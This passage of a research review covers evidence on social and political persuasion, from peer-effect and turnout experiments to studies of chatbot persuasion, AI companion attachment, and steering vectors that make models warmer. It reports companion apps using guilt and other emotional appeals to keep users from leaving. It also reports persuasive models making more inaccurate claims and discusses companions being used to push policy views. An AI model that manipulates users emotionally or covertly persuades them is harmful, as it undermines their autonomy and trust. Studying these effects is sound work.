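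Matching also changed the apparent effect of having several friends who had adopted. Before matching, each additional friend seemed to have more influence than the one before, which looks like complex contagion. This pattern appeared because groups with many adopters contained people who were more alike to begin with. After matching, each additional friend added the same amount or less. Closeness still seemed to matter. Users with stronger ties to their adopting friends were about twice as likely to adopt as those with weaker ties, though very close friends may also be more alike in unrecorded ways.

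*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) compares observational estimates of friends' influence with the results of a large randomised experiment on how information spreads on Facebook. Simple comparisons overstated friends' influence by 320%, so a true effect of 1 percentage point would have looked like 4.2. Adjusting for age, sex and similar facts hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error. Facebook keeps records of such behaviour, but few researchers have comparable records of what people believed about vaccines or immigration before they met their friends.

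### Experiments on voting

Many of the experiments on real friends and families are about voter turnout, partly because American states keep public records of who voted. The records do not show whom anyone voted for, so these experiments measure whether people can get each other to act, not whether they change each other's opinions.

One of the largest experiments on social influence took place on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a banner with a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 users saw the same banner without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no banner. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million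 users in the voting records.

Users who saw the banner with faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than either users who saw no banner or users who saw it without faces. In National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook*, the statistician Andrew Gelman said it made sense for weak messages to change behaviour by very small amounts.

Because Facebook had assigned the banners at random, Bond and colleagues could also compare people whose friends had seen the banner with people whose friends had not. They counted a friendship as "close" if it ranked in the top fifth for interaction on the site, after checking that frequent interaction went with closeness in real life. For each close friend who had seen the banner with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues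 estimated that about 60,000 people voted because they saw the banner themselves, and another 280,000 because their close friends saw it.

The total is larger for close friends mainly because the average user had about ten of them. Having one close friend see the banner had less effect on a user than seeing it directly. But the 0.224 points are an average over all those friends, many of whom probably ignored the banner or never mentioned it, so a friend who did bring it up may have had a much larger effect. The researchers could not tell what the friends did. Their estimate was also not very precise. When they randomly reshuffled the banners in a simulation, chance alone produced values of up to about 0.17 points.

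Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already sending people many reminders. Facebook's messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points among those assigned to receive them, and each close friend assigned to the banner added about 0.10 points. This time the researchers also tested news feed stories that told users a friend had voted, but assigning someone to see these stories had no detectable effect on their close friends' turnout. They estimated that the messages produced 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through close friends.

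Influence within a household can be much stronger. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, for comparison, an appeal to recycle. The recycling appeal matters because households where someone answers the door may differ from those where no one does. Nickerson then checked whether the other person voted. In both of his experiments, about 60% of the effect passed to that person. If the appeal made the person at the door 10 percentage points more likely to vote, for example, it made the other person about 6 points more likely.

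Nickerson's result could have happened without much persuasion. One person may have mentioned the election over dinner or offered the other a lift to the polling station. The effect also seems to stay within the household. *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, which describes two Danish experiments, cites an earlier trial in which the effect of mailings spread within households but not between them.

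Text messages allow a closer comparison between friends and mass messages. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) studied Outvote, an app for reminding friends to vote. Before the 2018 congressional elections, users picked people from their phone contacts, and the app led them through the list one message at a time. In longer lists, it skipped each contact with a 5% probability, creating a random comparison group.

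The users did not make the analysis easy. Many gave up partway through their lists, and some went back to text friends whom the app had skipped. Schein and colleagues concentrated on 27,464 contacts with reliable voting records who stood fairly high in the lists. Turnout was 78.88% among those the app did not skip and 75.86% among those it skipped, a difference of 3.02 points. But only 25.4% of contacts received a text because the app had not skipped them and would not have received one otherwise. The effect on these people was therefore

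3.02 / 0.254 ≈ 11.9 percentage points

After the researchers adjusted for 85 characteristics, such as age and past voting, the estimate was 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.3. By comparison, they cite an average effect of 0.44 points in experiments with mass texts from organisations. About 98% of the friends' messages used the app's standard wording or a slight variation on it, so the difference suggests that it mattered who sent the text. However, the two figures come from different experiments with different voters.

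The advantage was much less clear in 2020, when Schein, Blei and Green repeated the study on the same app during the presidential election. They estimated an effect of 2.21 points, with an interval from −2.30 to 6.72, so the true effect could have been several times that of a mass text, or zero. Turnout was at a record high that year, leaving fewer people to persuade. Schein and colleagues think this may explain the difference, but they could not test it.

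The content of the message can also matter a great deal. In *Social Pressure on Social Media*, Haenschen tagged people by name in Facebook posts that put social pressure on them to vote. In two experiments, this raised turnout by 15.8 to 24.3 points, far more than most campaigns achieve. Simple appeals to vote had no effect. In a third experiment, seeing other people pressured seemed to work only on new or infrequent voters. Someone who votes because friends are watching may not have changed their mind about anything, and this kind of pressure may work poorly on opinions that people can keep to themselves.

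### Knowledge and purchases

Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, ran one of the few large experiments to measure people's knowledge as well as their behaviour. They mapped the relationships of 24,702 people in 176 villages in the highlands of western Honduras by asking whom they spent free time with, whom they confided in and who their close friends were. Health workers then visited some of the households every month for 22 months and taught them about pregnancy, newborn babies and childhood illness, including that zinc helps to treat diarrhoea.

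The researchers randomly varied the share of households they visited in each village, from none to all. In some villages, they chose the households at random. In others, they picked random households and then visited one of each household's social contacts. The second method uses the "friendship paradox." On average, your friends have more friends than you do, because popular people appear on many people's lists of friends.

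About two years after the first survey, Airoldi and Christakis measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among all the villagers. Among people whose households had not been visited, they found significant changes in 18 of them. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and things that were easy to adopt spread more easily than hard ones. The effects reached friends of friends. By visiting people's contacts, the researchers also needed to visit fewer households to achieve a given change across a village.

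Beliefs can therefore spread through close personal networks outside the laboratory. But most people had several close contacts in their village, so the design does not isolate the effect of one friend. The lessons were also practical advice from health workers, not political claims that people already rejected. Even with nearly two years of visits, most of the 117 outcomes showed no significant spread.

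*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) reports an experiment on whether the number of friends matters. A marketing campaign encouraged either one or two of a person's friends, chosen at random, to share a coupon for a mobile data product. Signals from two friends reinforced each other, so their combined effect was larger than it would have been if each had worked independently.

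This differs from what Aral and colleagues found for Yahoo! Go, where each additional friend had the same effect or a smaller one. The coupon study has the stronger design because the number of friends who received encouragement was assigned at random. But it concerns a purchase, and a phone user may respond to two coupons for reasons that have little to do with whether two friends can make a doubtful claim more believable.

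### Campaigns, advertisements and online personalities

Messages from strangers seem to change people's votes very little. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, covering the usual methods of American campaigns, including letters, phone calls and visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they contacted voters months before the election, but the effect faded before election day. Persuasion was also easier in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

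Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reached a similar conclusion about political advertisements in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small* (2020). During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched either one of 49 political advertisements or something unrelated. On average, an advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments measured the effect on people who had been shown an advertisement, so the effects cannot be small because people failed to notice it.

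The friends' text messages, which had an effect of 8.3 points, reminded people to vote, something many of them already half intended to do, while the advertisements tried to change whom they supported. The larger effect of the texts therefore doesn't show that friends are many times more persuasive. Strangers can also raise turnout. Schein and colleagues note that two decades of experiments have found substantial effects from phone calls and door-to-door canvassing, though mass emails and texts usually add less than a percentage point.

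Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter used accounts that often posed as ordinary Americans, though few of their readers can have had a relationship with them. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Most of the exposure went to people who already identified strongly as Republicans, which left the campaign few people to convert. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study was observational, however, and a survey of that size could miss a small effect.

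People can also feel close to someone who does not know them. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 American elections. The researchers encouraged adults aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive online creators for several months. Some creators posted mostly about politics, while others posted mostly about other subjects and only occasionally about politics. Participants who were paid for doing well on quizzes about the videos adopted more liberal policy positions, and the effects were larger than those usually found for campaign contact.

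The creators who seldom discussed politics had more effect per political video, and participants considered them more trustworthy. Trust that someone gains by talking about cooking or sport may therefore carry over to politics. But participants were paid to keep watching, so the experiment does not show how many would have done so without payment. They also saw many videos over several months, so repetition must explain some of the difference between the videos' effect and that of a single advertisement.

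### Conversation and closeness

People trust a close friend more than an advertiser, and they can have a conversation with the friend. Experiments on shared news come close to isolating the effect of trust, because participants read the same article and only the person who passes it on changes. In *News Recommendations from Social Media Opinion Leaders*, Jason Turcotte and colleagues (2015) showed people a news story that appeared to come either from one of their real Facebook friends or directly from a news outlet. A friend's recommendation increased participants' trust in the outlet and their interest in following it. The effect was larger when they regarded the friend as a good source of information and advice.

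In a 2017 experiment by the Media Insight Project, 1,489 adults saw a health article that a public figure seemed to have shared. Whether they trusted that person affected their opinion of the article more than whether it came from the Associated Press or an invented website. But the article was shared by a public figure rather than a friend, and neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether they remembered the articles or changed their views because of them.

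Deep canvassing, by contrast, uses conversations between strangers. A canvasser spends about ten minutes at a voter's door, asks for their opinion without judging it, and exchanges personal stories with them. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla tested this with 501 voters in Miami, some of whom talked about transgender people while the others talked about recycling. The first kind of conversation made voters feel more warmly towards transgender people, and the change lasted at least three months. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers had this effect.

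In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman later tested which part of the conversation mattered. Their three experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In one, canvassers used only arguments about immigration with some voters and also exchanged personal stories with others. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but voters who also exchanged stories became less hostile to unauthorised immigrants and remained so for at least four months. The change was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past about three others. The result applies only to people who opened the door and were willing to talk.

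These canvassers were strangers, so friendship cannot explain their success. Friends may therefore persuade better than advertisers partly because they listen, tell stories about themselves and do not make the other person feel judged. Not all friends and relatives talk this way, and a husband who lectures his wife about immigration every evening might do worse than a patient canvasser. To find out what closeness adds, researchers would have to randomly assign people to have the same conversation with either a friend or a stranger, then measure their beliefs months later. Unlike a canvasser on a ten-minute visit, a friend can resume the conversation the following week. A chatbot can do that too, and researchers can have it hold the same kind of conversation with thousands of people.

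## What a conversation with an AI does to opinions

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people talk once with a chatbot they have never used before and will not use again. These experiments measure persuasion without friendship, so they give a baseline for judging what closeness adds.

### Conversation and information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of the largest such experiments. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then talked for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these people's opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive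 conversation.

Some participants read a 200-word argument by the model instead of talking with it. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the strongest models in early 2025, moved opinions by 10.5 points, 52% more than its written argument, which moved them by about 7. For the older GPT-4o, the advantage of conversation was 41%. Much of a chatbot's effect therefore comes from arguments that also persuade people in writing. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

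Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Scientific American described an experiment in which more than 2,000 American adults talked with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences shifted towards the AI's candidate by only a couple of points on a 100-point scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the models' instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. The simplest instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or imitate deep canvassing, the non-judgmental exchange that works for human canvassers. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction. Across strategies, each additional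 fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

Asking for facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on four newer models. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13, and on average it made no difference. With or without it, the models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. They raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video.

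The models often get facts wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use information. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Still, false claims do not seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

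A model's training also mattered more than its size. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the weaker GPT-4o version, so a company would not need a frontier model to make its chatbot persuasive.

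Tailoring the argument to the listener added surprisingly little, 0.43 points on average and no more than 1 with any method. In the simplest version, the researchers told the model how strongly a participant agreed with the statement and why. In others, they trained models on this information together with nine facts such as the person's age, gender and political party. But a companion may learn much more over several months than a questionnaire reveals, such as whom a man admires, which arguments he has already rejected and that he worries about money at the end of each month. These experiments didn't test how much such knowledge would help it persuade him.

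### Contests with human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders. Participants chatted by text about one of ten British policies without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included random members of the public, the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers had typically held some 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the random members of the public, the best persuader could win a £1,000 prize.

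The AI models moved opinions by about 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

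Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 accepted. In two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation. Their effect on opinions rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

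The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to match the length and timing of their replies. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, whereas the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers made some of the models write replies of roughly the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. The difference between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

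The limit also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, and 7 points lower on how well it understood them. This fits the idea that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information than a person can type, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment does not show how much each matters. A companion that sends short messages, as a friend would, might lose this advantage. It would then be about as persuasive as a well-prepared debating champion, and still more persuasive than most people's friends.

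Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. One conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months, but the researchers did not test whether further conversations would sustain or increase it.

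The researchers also did not test an AI against anyone the participants knew. Text messages from friends before the 2018 American elections seemed to raise turnout far more than mass texts do. The researchers mention this as a reason to doubt that the AI's lead over strangers would hold against people the listener already trusts.

### Petitions and donations

People can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up, so a change in their stated opinion may not affect what they do. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Some participants first talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers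 by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised the average donation to the organisation by about 8 pence.

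Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots that most increased support for a petition also did the most to increase signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but collected the fewest signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine all the strategies, such as stirring emotion or helping the person plan when and how to act.

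The likely reason is that the conversations improved attitudes mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who already had. The evidence that the two effects are unrelated is not very strong, however. All eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts, and with so few strategies, the researchers could easily have missed a modest correlation. Still, the results suggest that an AI could get people to act on a view they already hold without changing their minds.

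### Getting people to listen

Researchers paid all these participants to take part, so reception was almost certain, whereas a voter can delete a message unread.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to put a price on both reception and acceptance. They first compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points at once and by about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then estimated what it would cost a campaign to achieve such a change outside an experiment:

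cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds

For an unskippable YouTube advertisement, they used a price of $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. They assumed the lasting effect would be only 1% of what they had measured, or 0.05 percentage points, because people pay less attention to advertisements at home than in a survey. That is one persuaded voter per 2,000 showings, at a cost of $100.

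For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If the conversations had the full 5-point effect, the cost per persuaded voter would be $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them from a survey panel reduced it to $48.

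These figures do not show that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements, because Chen and colleagues assumed that outside the experiment a chatbot would keep all of its effect and an advertisement only 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of the chatbot's.

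Their trial is more useful as evidence that few people want to talk politics with a chatbot. Even when offered $1, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1%) wrote more than one message. The researchers estimated that the conversations would persuade 57,000 people if half of all American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate.

Campaigns had the same difficulty in 2026, when several used AI models to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one Democrat in West Virginia who used the models despite being "personally pretty against AI". Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group that supported the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over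 10,000 of them, about 1%, replied.

Companies that sell the service sometimes give higher figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at one firm said 5–10% of people reply and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one for every hundred texts. Part of the gap may be because the firm texts the same people more than once.

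The economics writer Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot. Suppose each of those replies had led to a conversation as effective as the ones in the contest with debaters, which moved opinions by 12.9 points. The average opinion among everyone the campaign texted would then have shifted by

0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points

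and by much less several months later.

Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, and that it is harder to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues similarly that the overall influence of any digital content depends on how many people see it as well as how much it changes each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this applies to their own results, noting that messages differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness, so a modest argument that millions see can matter more than a brilliant one that hardly anyone reads.

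Tadepalli argues that the persuasive effects found in experiments have not translated into influence in the real world. AIs may win debates, "but they can't make you listen". Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, so they should have done better than the polls predicted if the advertisements had worked. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above level two on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread.

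This is weak evidence against conversational persuasion. Most of the money went on advertisements, which are still broadcasts even if AI makes them cheaper to produce. Polls also miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. A shift of 0.2 points from the text conversations would be invisible in an election result, even if the chatbots were very persuasive to the few people who replied. The midterms are therefore better evidence about whether people receive a chatbot's message than about whether they accept it.

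Tadepalli also doubts that the experiments measure acceptance properly. People who volunteer to discuss politics with a chatbot may not hold their views very firmly, and they may trust it more than they would trust an account on social media. In the contest with human persuaders, 48% of the participants who began by opposing a position supported it after talking with an AI, which is some evidence against the first point. But the most stubborn people may never sign up for such a study, and paying participants cannot show how those people would react.

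### The attention a companion already has

A company that runs an AI companion does not have to recruit people to talk to it, which is where the campaigns failed. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 on each conversation, and all but 5 cents of that went on getting someone to start it. Users of a companion start conversations themselves, perhaps every evening. If a companion argued for some policy and was only as persuasive as the researchers' chatbot, 5 cents of computing would give it a 5% chance of changing a user's mind. With the same generous assumption that none of the effect is lost outside the experiment, the cost would be about $1 per persuaded user, compared with $48 to $74 for a campaign.

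Nobody has measured that figure, but it depends only on the user already listening, not on affection or trust. A companion could also try to persuade the user again the next day, whereas each experiment described here tested only one or a few conversations.

People who pay attention to a companion may still ignore it when it brings up politics, though. A woman who opens the app to talk about a bad day at work may change the subject when it mentions the tram line, and she may delete the app if it keeps bringing it up. The company would then have lost a customer and failed to persuade her. But she would have read the argument at least once, while about 98% of voters in the campaign that Tadepalli cites never answered the chatbot.

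## What attachment to an AI adds to its influence

Attachment could help an AI persuade someone in two ways. A user who would miss his companion may be more willing to hear out its argument (reception), and he may believe it more readily than he would believe a stranger (acceptance). Experiments show that people can become somewhat attached to an AI within a month. Far fewer experiments have tested whether this attachment makes people easier to persuade, and so far there is little sign that it does.

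### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

Kirk and colleagues ran the most careful study of how attachment forms, a trial that followed their survey of 2,028 British adults. They compared AI that avoids a bond with the user to relationship-seeking AI, which behaves as if it wanted one. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves.

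Telling a model to be friendly would have been unreliable, because a participant can tell it to stop. Kirk and colleagues altered the model's internal workings instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes through a series of layers. From thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers computed a further list of numbers, v, known as a steering vector. Adding v to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model from Meta, they replaced the activations h with

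h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model was at its warmest, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual.

Each participant got one of five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss their own health, careers and relationships, and the other half to debate British policies. They also gave the model notes on its earlier conversations with a randomly chosen half of the participants. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

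In the first conversation, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm models and come to like the cold ones more.

Participants became more attached to the AI over the month, even as they felt less and less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment by asking them every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. On average, users of warm models scored 6 points higher than users of cold ones. Sadness increased with every model, slightly faster with the warm ones, but most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

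The subject of the conversations also affected attachment, in some respects more than warmth did:

| Measure (0–100) | Warm AI compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |

Reliance here means wanting to talk over problems with the AI between sessions, and using its information or acting on its advice. It is the closest of these measures to influence, and talking about one's own life raised it more than three times as much as the AI's warmth did. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations also widened over the month, from 7 points to 10. An AI that people consult about their marriages might therefore influence them more than a warmer one they use for debates.

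Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but the model's notes about them had mostly no effect on how much they liked it or how attached they became. This may be partly because warmth makes people feel remembered. Even when the models had no notes, people thought the warm ones remembered more about them than the cold ones did.

Asking people about their feelings may prompt them to report some, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and gave them the choice to leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took time and earned them nothing extra, though some probably stayed just to be polite. After a month of conversations, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session. But people who had talked with warm models were not detectably more likely to stay than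 those who had talked with cold ones.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the warmest setting, people liked the model less and became less attached to it, perhaps because emotional displays from a machine start to seem false. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored the equivalent of λ = 0.28. If the trend continued, typical models could have reached λ = 0.5 during 2026 without any company aiming for it.

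These are average effects on ordinary adults who were paid to talk to an AI, and most were modest. About 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less, the pattern that worried the researchers most. This pattern was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, by about one extra case per 11 people. On average, participants saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend. Someone who has chosen a companion and talked with it every night for two years may be much more attached than anyone in this trial.

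### What the trial measured about persuasion

Kirk and colleagues collected data on persuasion. Half of the participants discussed politics with the AI, choosing from 25 topics. The AI argued for a policy, and participants rated their support for it before and after each conversation. Participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI each week, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. These data could show whether the warm models were more persuasive and whether any advantage grew over the weeks, but Kirk and colleagues left that analysis for a separate paper.

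Participants did change their beliefs on one question, whether AI systems are really conscious or have feelings. After a month, those who had used a warm model rated this about 5 points more likely than those who had used a cold one, though most still thought that AI is not conscious. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was less than 1 point, which could have been chance. Repeated contact with a friendly AI can therefore change what people believe about AI in general, even though the researchers did not tell it to argue for this.

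It is hard to know how far this extends to other beliefs. The warm models talked as if they had emotions, so participants may have accepted what the AI said about itself or drawn their own conclusions from how it behaved. Either way, the AI was itself part of the evidence, which a companion would not be if the subject were something like a tram line.

### Keeping the user from leaving

Companies that sell companions profit from attachment because it keeps customers on the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, examines one way companies use it. The study analysed 1,200 real farewells on six popular companion apps and found that about four in ten replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a photograph still to share, and some carried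 on as if the user had not said goodbye. A few role-played physically holding the user back. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a companion can be built without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

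In the terms used for persuasion, these appeals slightly increase reception but may reduce acceptance, since someone who writes five more messages to complain about being guilt-tripped is unlikely to take advice. None of the appeals was meant to change a belief, and the participants had only just started using the chatbot. An attached user might forgive a clinging reply, or even find it touching, but would also have more to lose if it made them distrust the relationship.

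### Warmth without a relationship

If warmth helps an AI persuade, an effect might appear within a single conversation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people. Participants read that Harborview, a fictional city, planned to build an automatic flood barrier, and that experts had recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks at the expense of other public services. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and could revise both answers afterward.

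Every version of the assistant drew on the same prewritten arguments. The warm version opened by praising the question and added emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. For example, a nurse might get an analogy with a hospital ward. Other participants talked with a version that was both warm and tailored, or one that was neither.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive. An assistant with both was more persuasive than one with either alone, but no more persuasive than the plain one. In all four groups, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in these decisions.

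Earlier research had suggested that warmth makes a chatbot more persuasive. In one study that Yazan and colleagues cite, people who saw a chatbot as warmer gave more when it asked for a charitable donation, but generous people may simply be more inclined to describe chatbots as warm. The link between trust and persuasion in the Harborview experiment is similarly hard to interpret. Participants who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded by it, but warmth and tailoring had no detectable effect on persuasion through trust.

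The experiment gives stronger evidence that emojis don't persuade people than that friendship doesn't. A stock compliment from an unfamiliar assistant can seem insincere, and an analogy with someone's hobby may distract when the subject is flooding. Participants also had no prior opinion about Harborview, so they had little reason to resist. A friendly tone might matter more on a question they already cared about. Even so, the listening and storytelling of deep canvassing did not make chatbots more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues tested them on real political issues, which suggests that sounding like a friend is not enough.

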